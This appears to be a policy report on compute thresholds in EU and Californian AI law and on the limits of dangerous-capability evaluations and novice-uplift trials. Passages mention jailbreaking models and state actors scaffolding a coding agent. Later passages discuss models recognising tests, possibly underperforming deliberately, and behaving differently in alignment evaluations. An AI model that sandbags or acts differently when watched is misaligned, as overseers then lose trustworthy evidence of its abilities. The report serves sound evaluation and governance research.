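A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but what people can do with the model may still change. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI define "non-model gains" as improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. They divide these gains into three kinds.

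Inference gain comes from spending more computation on inference, which means running a trained model. A user can let the model reason for longer, or sample many answers and combine them. Goemans and colleagues report that with one such technique, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, about 28 times the 15 trillion in the previous section's worked example. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens.

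In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, if the model samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative and were not measured. The legal point is still sound, because the EU's threshold and the one in President Biden's revoked order count training compute and ignore inference, as do the definitions in California and New York.

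Systems gain comes from what people build around a model: tools, elaborate instructions, or scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that lets the model work through a task in many steps and call on copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, became the first of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, in 2024. Google also developed the model, but other teams have built systems that find vulnerabilities too. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scaffolds are cheap compared with training, and once someone publishes how to build one, others can copy it.

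The third kind, asset gain, comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified weapons data, unpublished software flaws or specialised laboratory equipment. Outsiders can hardly estimate the size of these gains because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. The American threshold is a thousand times the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³. Only a few organisations hold such assets, though, and many of them are governments.

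These examples show that a compute count can miss a great deal, but not how often it does, because Goemans and colleagues chose them to support a position and ran no experiment of their own. Two models can also score equally on a reasoning test without being equally dangerous. Compute may still be partly useful as a filter because, according to the same paper, complex scaffolds can help strong models more than weak ones. If so, the models with the most training compute still have the most room for later improvement, and a compute filter would catch them first. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules based on the model remain useful, and want to add others, such as rules for the companies that offer AI systems and the cloud services that run them.

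### Which models cross the lines

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations by October 2025. These models included recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and Carnegie expected other large developers to follow soon.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold should rise quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a company whose largest run took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in October 2025 would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ about eight months later. A company at 10²⁵ would need 20 months. This extrapolation could fail if developers shift their spending from pre-training to inference.

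Carnegie noted that DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 fell below the American training-compute threshold, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training compute may give some indication of how capable a model is, but very little of how well its developer protected it against misuse. Unlike the threshold's weaknesses described above, this one would remain even if capability could be measured perfectly.

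Compute thresholds also produce errors in the other direction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. This puts it permanently above the EU's threshold, so the presumption covers it just as it would a new model of the same size, even as newer and smaller models overtake it.

### Corrections in the EU

The EU's legislators anticipated both errors. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have them.

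Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption. It must send its arguments with its notification and show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the European Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. This procedure corrects false alarms, but the provider needs convincing evidence of what its model cannot do, which requires the measurement that the compute threshold was meant to avoid at the first stage.

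The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), these include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, test results and the model's reach in the European market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having a high impact on that market.

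Designation is the only one of these corrections that can catch a particular dangerous model below the 10²⁵ threshold. But it depends on someone noticing the model, and the provider has no duty to draw attention to it. Of the evidence on the list, the Commission could learn the number of parameters early, but it can see test results only after training and user numbers only after release. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

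Finally, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

A review would first have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. At fourfold growth a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would become 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. If the law is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. At threefold improvement a year, the slowest estimate, it would drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ over the same period. The two results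 differ by a factor of 144, and counting operations more accurately would not show which one to use.

Heim and Koessler add that regulators might raise the compute threshold if the models above it turned out to pose little risk, or if cheaper chips brought so many small companies under the rules that neither the companies nor the regulators could cope. They might lower it if more people became willing and able to misuse AI.

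### Corrections in California

California has no procedure for rebutting the threshold or designating a model below it. It relies on a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which recommends changes to the legislature. Under an earlier version of SB 53, the Attorney General could have adjusted the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations "to address opposition concerns", and excluded models below the compute threshold at the same time. Changing the number now requires a new statute, so correcting a threshold that drifts by a factor of at least three a year may have to wait until a majority of legislators supports it.

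The California Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports shows no filing date for it (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department took public comments until June 2026. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria, which include early, simple and verifiable determination, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of interested parties. Developers can determine compute early and fairly simply, but outsiders find it hard to verify. None of the criteria directly addresses how closely the measure follows catastrophic risk. However, the definitions must "accurately reflect technological developments", so the department could propose a different metric.

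Proposals from the Governor of California may supersede the review. In November 2026 he announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a standard applies to every company, regulators don't need to count compute to know whom it covers. But someone would still have to decide how much testing each model needs, or the smallest developer would face the same burden as the largest.

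### Triggers based on the company

Governor Newsom asked Bommasani and colleagues for advice before SB 53 became law. They compare thresholds by when the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue is fairly easy to measure and verify. It also doesn't depend on what counts as training, so a company can't avoid a revenue threshold by moving computation from training to inference.

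But revenue measures a company's resources, not its models, so the report advises against ordinary company thresholds. DeepSeek shows that a fairly small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by measures such as staff numbers. Yet a large retailer or bank that is only trying out AI would exceed almost any general revenue limit.

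SB 53 combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, which keeps out retailers and banks that train no frontier model. It also means that a company falls outside the strictest rules if it stays below either threshold. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill. A young company that has raised billions from investors but sells little would have the lighter duties even if its model were the most capable in the world.

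A threshold based on research spending might cover such a company. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists more than $500 million in annual AI research and development among its criteria, along with capital raised, AI revenue, valuation, staff numbers and compute above 10²⁶. This spending includes work on scaffolding and inference that a training count leaves out. But a company that designs chips, runs a search engine and trains models has to decide how much of its engineers' time is AI research, just as a developer has to decide which operations are training.

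The cost of a single training run is a more specific measure. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a limit of $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that sum would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the same limit would allow about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations two years later. A fixed dollar limit therefore allows more computation over time, while better algorithms make each operation more effective.

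### Triggers based on capability

A rule with a capability trigger would apply once a model reached a certain score on a test, such as a test of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The rule would still work if models came to need less compute to become dangerous, since they would still reach that score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessments of leading AI companies, says that defining triggers this way makes clear that capabilities are the real concern, but that regulators more often use compute, revenue or spending.

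A general score can miss a specialised system, such as a model trained on certain kinds of biological data that might do badly on broad tests of reasoning and still be dangerous in its own field. A legislature could write a separate test for each danger, but it would need to know the dangers in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if the legislature instead tied the threshold to recent progress, a slowdown in general scores could leave very few systems covered.

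A capability test comes later than a compute estimate, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A rule based on test scores can therefore govern the model's release but not the security of its training run. Improvements outside the model also affect the score. A test at release shows what the model did with the tools and computing budget of that test, and someone may give it better tools a month later. Changing the trigger from compute to capability accounts for such improvements only if regulators repeat the tests or the testers correctly guess what users will build.

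| Trigger | When someone can know the figure | Problem it removes | Problem it brings back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Having to test a model before any duty applies | The link with capability changes from year to year |
| Company revenue | After the accounting year | Counting operations | Small companies can build strong models |
| AI research spending | After the accounting year | Ignoring work done after training | Deciding which spending counts |
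| Capability score | After training | Drift between compute and capability | Whether the test is valid, and what users add later |
| Number of users | After release | Guessing how widely people will rely on a model | Too late for duties during training, and hard to count for open models |

Because these weaknesses differ, Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with another measure. Adding capability tests would identify more of the strongest models, and adding user numbers would identify more of the most widely used ones. How much a pairing helps depends on whether the law requires both conditions or only one. In the EU one is enough, since the Commission can designate a popular model below 10²⁵, so the second measure can add models that the compute threshold misses. California requires both for its strictest duties, so the second measure can only narrow what the compute threshold covers.

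## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, the EU and California expect its developer to find out what it can do. Developers do this with capability evaluations, which are tests meant to show a model's abilities, especially what harm it could do or help with. Legislators described fairly precisely who has this duty, but they left it mostly to companies and a young field of research to decide how to test and which results should cause alarm.

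### The wording of the duties

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a protocol or what result would count as a failure. It is also hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because many people must agree on it before it becomes standardised, and by then researchers may have developed a better one.

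In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Providers can follow the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time. The baseline therefore depends on what the regulated companies accept, and a provider has to exceed it by an amount that nobody has fixed.

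An appendix to the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour". Results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity), usable as a guide to the model's behaviour outside it (external validity), and reproducible by other researchers. The glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show internal validity but gives no number. The Code is more specific about resources. Evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, and suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as a model that has already passed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A provider that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

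SB 53 does not require any particular test. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

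California requires testing indirectly, by making large developers comply with their own frameworks. A company that promised to run a particular virology test must run it, while one that promised only to assess biological risk has much more freedom. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. As long as the science of testing is unsettled, a developer can defend many readings of a result as reasonable.

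### Choosing the threats

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that the leading developers' safety plans share. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying the release. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. In practice, someone also has to grade the model's work and compare it with what people can do without the model. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

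The list of harms comes from threat scenarios, which describe who might cause harm, what they want and where a model would help them. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators may be able to cover deliberate misuse if they work with experts and can find every route an attacker could find. They think this is much harder for harm a model causes on its own initiative, because the model may find routes no human has thought of.

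Public tests of AI models cover some capabilities far more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The analysis sorted the questions by the kinds of capability that concern EU regulators. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 per cent concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2 per cent its reliability, and about 7 per cent everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without human help.

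The Code of Practice lists all three of these among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The analysis covered only public benchmarks, so private tests for these capabilities may exist. But a regulator comparing two companies' models on self-replication has no common set of public questions and must rely on the tests each company designed for itself.

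### From a threat to a set of tasks

Evaluators cannot ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so they use proxy tasks. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a proxy can support a claim of safety only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but they could still cross it by boat. Similarly, failure at a proxy task does not show that a model is safe if the model or its user can reach the harmful result by a route the evaluators did not consider.

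Even in published research, the link between a test's task and the ability it is meant to measure is often weak. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere, reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and examines how each one established that its benchmark measures what it is supposed to. It calls for better practices and reporting standards, provides a checklist for benchmark designers, and warns that unrecognised weak links can lead to policies without a sound basis in evidence. Because the review covers benchmarks in general, it is a better guide to common practice in the field than to the quality of any particular test for dangerous capabilities.

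Some tasks are faulty. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed ways of judging the outcome. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the right answer is to leave a booking unchanged and the marking script checks only its final state. In a safety test, the same kind of fault could give a model credit for caution when it had merely failed to act.

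In biology, proxy tasks can overstate the danger. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in laboratory experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test. But in a 2025 laboratory trial, described below, novices who used AI models were no more likely to complete the work than those who did not. A low score would still be reassuring, because a model that cannot answer troubleshooting questions is unlikely to help a beginner much, but the test can no longer provide that reassurance once the best models score highly.

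### Getting the best out of the model

A failed attempt shows only that the model could not do the task with the help it had. That help, called elicitation, is the prompting, tools, extra training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Signatories to the Code must elicit at least as much from a model as the attackers in their threat scenarios could, and must also test it with the kind of software and tools they expect its users to have.

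The number of attempts is part of elicitation. A model that solves a problem in 20 per cent of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Both figures are accurate, but the second looks much more alarming. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, had published about their methods. According to one entry, a developer reported five-attempt results for some weapons-related tests and flexible limits on the amount of text the model could produce in its cyber tests. Readers who compare two companies' scores need to know such details for both.

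Scaffolding is part of elicitation too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites BioVeil MATRIX, an evaluation of biological AI agents, as direct evidence that scaffolding can raise a system's capability above that of the bare model. Scaffolding can also lead a system to give help that the bare model would have withheld.

Refusals can also hide an ability. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models on a long virology problem without human users, they scored every refusal as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what an ordinary customer would get, but it understates what someone could get after talking the model out of its safety rules. The Code tells providers to give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower the score.

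How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. When the concern is misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to show they have done enough, provided that evaluators can retrain the model and use a version without safety training while the public has only monitored access, because evaluators then have a clear advantage over any attacker. When the concern is what a model might do by itself, evaluators have to bring out nearly everything it can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have. The model may even recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

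### Marking the answers

A computer can mark a multiple-choice question. Long answers and records of an agent's actions often need human judges, or other AI models acting as judges, and different judges may disagree. Simple agreement rates make this look like less of a problem than it is. Suppose two markers each pass 90 per cent of answers at random. They will agree on 82 per cent of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read any of them. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

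κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two real markers with the same pass rates agree on 85 per cent of answers, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a related scale, for scores that decide whether a company may release a system or has complied with a rule, and 0.70 for other safety scores.

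Few papers on agent evaluation give readers enough information to apply such a standard. Caban surveyed 55 papers published between 2022 and 2026 and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. By a broader criterion, the measure was missing, incomplete or unsuited to the way the marking was organised in about 80 per cent of the papers. This figure is less reliable because the four raters' estimates ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. Three of the raters were language models, which Caban chose because he was examining AI marking. He selected the papers to illustrate the main types of failure, so the percentages do not describe the whole literature.

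Some tasks don't need a second marker. If the task is to break into a test computer and read a secret file, a script can check whether the model got the contents. Three of the four benchmarks that Caban examined closely use a fixed rule of this kind, so there is no agreement between markers to measure. The rule can still check the wrong thing, as it did in the airline tasks.

Some tests also need a simulated user for the agent to talk to, usually played by another language model. In a study of shopping tasks that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. If a company set its threshold at 50 per cent, a 9-point difference could put the same agent above or below it.

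Caban argues that such errors multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70 per cent of its validity in task writing, 80 per cent in simulating users and 75 per cent in marking, it keeps at most 42 per cent overall (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He presents this as a rough model, and he could not quantify the marking stage for any of the benchmarks he examined. The model is a useful warning against checking only one stage, but a regulator could not use it to calculate how far to trust a score.

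### Choosing the comparison

A model's test score means little by itself, because what matters for misuse is how much better a person does with the model than without it. Researchers usually call this difference uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. The guidelines do not use the informal label "uplift study" as a main term, because it does not specify how a study works, exactly what it estimates or in which direction the effect goes. Two companies could both report "no significant uplift" after comparing their models with different things, such as a search engine, an older model or a human tutor.

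The comparison group can make a result look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the study's longest tasks. Some of the novices' lead may therefore come from the extra time. This difference in time does not affect the comparison between novices with and without AI, which is the better measure of uplift.

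Even an "internet only" control group is becoming artificial, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Both of the trials described below had to keep the control group from using AI features. The comparison still isolates the effect of AI, but searching the internet without AI no longer quite matches anything a would-be attacker would do.

### Two trials with novices

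*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what the researchers describe as the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. For eight weeks both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together imitate how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials to use. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

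Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help more with single steps. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

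The trial could have missed a real effect of AI on the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Far fewer people finished than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A company that runs a small trial of a hard task is therefore likely to find "no significant uplift" even if its model helps considerably. A regulator reading the summary would need the sample size and success rates to notice this problem.

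Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, either with AI or without. Across eight sets of tasks, participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. A few participants found some of the test questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI, so the true effect may be somewhat different. Only ten people answered the written questions, so it is also hard to know how well the result would apply to others.

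*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That is plausible, since participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. But the trials also measured different things. One counted people who completed a long sequence of tasks, and the other counted correct answers.

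Participants in both studies failed to make full use of the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory study, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. All participants had four hours of training in using AI. A trial with better-trained users would probably find more uplift, and the biosecurity review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

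### From a trial to real harm

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so success in the trial would not have shown that someone could do the whole job alone. Newer models and better tools could increase the help that novices get. The results could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and the trial gives no way to work out which. One of the risks that SB 53 covers is "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that contributes to mass casualties or very costly damage. Estimating that risk from a success rate in cell culture requires a long series of judgements about attackers, materials and defences.

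Such trials are also slow. The laboratory sessions alone took 39 working days, almost twice the 20 that the Code gives as suitable for most evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running, and the paper came out six months after it ended. Developers who want a result before release will therefore usually have to rely on question sets and shorter tasks, and run an occasional long trial to check whether those tasks are predictive.

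Other industries have had decades to check their safety tests against what happens in use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that drug regulators do not expect trials to find every side effect. Doctors and manufacturers report problems after a drug goes on sale, and regulators use the reports to correct earlier judgements. Regulators learned this way that a COVID-19 vaccine could inflame the heart in some young men, and they changed the recommended dosage for that group. Car safety tests also improved as regulators learned more about why people died in crashes. By contrast, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 covered how people interact with it.

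Checking a test against real-world harm works better for common harms than for catastrophic ones. Millions of vaccinations produce enough side effects to reveal a pattern, but waiting for attacks would be an unacceptable way to calibrate a test for biological weapons. Cyber evaluations are easier to check because attackers break into computers every day and investigators can sometimes establish whether AI helped.

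### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model fails all 20 of its attempts to break into a test computer. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as almost 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail 20 times in a row about 12 per cent of the time. For larger samples with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a figure close to the 95 per cent upper bound.

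| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success. With 20 attempts, the evaluator will see none more than four times out of five. An evaluator who saw no successes could truthfully write that the model "never succeeded" after either number of attempts.

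Whether a 1 per cent success rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who uses software to try a break-in 1,000 times would expect ten successes, and each would be obvious when it happened. Someone who needs several weeks in a laboratory for every attempt, and may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one, would gain much less from the same rate. The Code's "large enough" sample should therefore be larger for cyberattacks than for many biological tasks.

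The calculation is also too optimistic if many of the attempts repeat the same tasks. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and the model can either do a task or not. Repeating a task then adds almost no information about other tasks, so the effective sample size is 30 and the upper bound is about 9.5 per cent. The figures also hold only for the prompts, tools and time limit used in the test, so testers need a new set of attempts if a better scaffold becomes available.

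Large samples cost money, particularly for agents that work for hours on each task. Even a set of ordinary benchmarks can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that in 2022, one run of HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones.

### The case for using imperfect tests

Evaluations can go wrong in many ways, but Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, considers it as serious a mistake for regulators to disregard them as to trust them. Policymakers have to make decisions about AI anyway, and without a flawed test they usually have no evidence at all. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, he argues, especially if the people who receive it understand what it measured.

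A test that often misses a dangerous ability can still be worth running. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has such an ability, and a test finds the ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the test doesn't find the ability, the chance that the model has it falls from 50 to 29 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.7). But if the ability were building a weapon, 29 per cent would be far too high for anyone to call the model safe.

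Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably evaluate their models even when they cannot justify the assumptions behind the evaluation, but they object to then using a failure to find dangerous capabilities as an argument for safety. When a model succeeds at a task, that is fairly direct evidence that it can do the task, provided the marking is right. A failure is evidence of safety only if the evaluators considered the right threats, chose suitable tasks and got the model to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to stop development when a developer cannot justify these assumptions. They say developers cannot currently justify many of them, so the proposal is much stricter than it may first appear.

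Manheim's argument is strongest for comparisons. If one developer runs the same test in the same way on two of its models, many of the errors will affect both, so the difference between the scores may be informative even if neither score means much by itself. Comparisons between companies are harder because a newer model may have seen the questions during training and developers may have aimed for better results on well-known tests.

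### What evaluators want developers to publish

Manheim says that to judge a test result, readers need to know exactly what the evaluators did, who they were, which version of the model they tested, what tools it had and what it produced. Readers also need context, such as how earlier versions performed and whether the test is a valid measure of the risk. Someone also has to decide in advance what the developer will do about the result. Several checklists already exist, including STREAM for tests of dangerous misuse, BetterBench for technical benchmarks and a preliminary list from the research organisation RAND for general-purpose models. The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard for evaluating language models.

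Other proposals would add to these lists. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and defend their assumptions about threats, tasks and elicitation, and have outside experts review them. Caban wants every report to state how well the graders agreed. But if everything is published, developers could train their models on the test questions, and attackers could get ideas from detailed threat scenarios. Manheim accepts that some audits need secret tests, which the public cannot check.

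The Code of Practice requires providers to give much of this information to the AI Office, but not to the public. They must submit all relevant results, with descriptions of the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with human performance. They do not have to state the number of attempts or the margin of error separately, although a good description would include both. They must also attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would have a 97 per cent chance of including a bad record if a fault had spoiled half of an evaluation's records, but only a 41 per cent chance if it had spoiled a tenth. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

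California's summaries are public from the start, but a developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The statute does not require the summary to include sample sizes, elicitation methods or comparison groups. A developer could report that its model failed every attempt at a dangerous task without disclosing whether there were 20 attempts or 300.

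## When models recognise tests and tests become too easy

An evaluation can stop supporting a rule even if neither changes. The model, or the company that trains it, may adapt to the test, so the score no longer reflects behaviour elsewhere. Models may also improve until every strong one passes. Both problems affected leading tests in 2026, and they need different remedies.

### Recognising a test

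Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The model may mention the test in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly read. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A regulator could still trust tests of a model that always recognised them but behaved the same regardless.

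The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives its user, rather than what it can do.

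Anthropic's system card for the model, the test results a developer publishes at release, gives a lower figure for something narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The two figures don't conflict, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about the direction or size of the effect, so an outside reader cannot tell whether those transcripts make the model look better or worse than it is.

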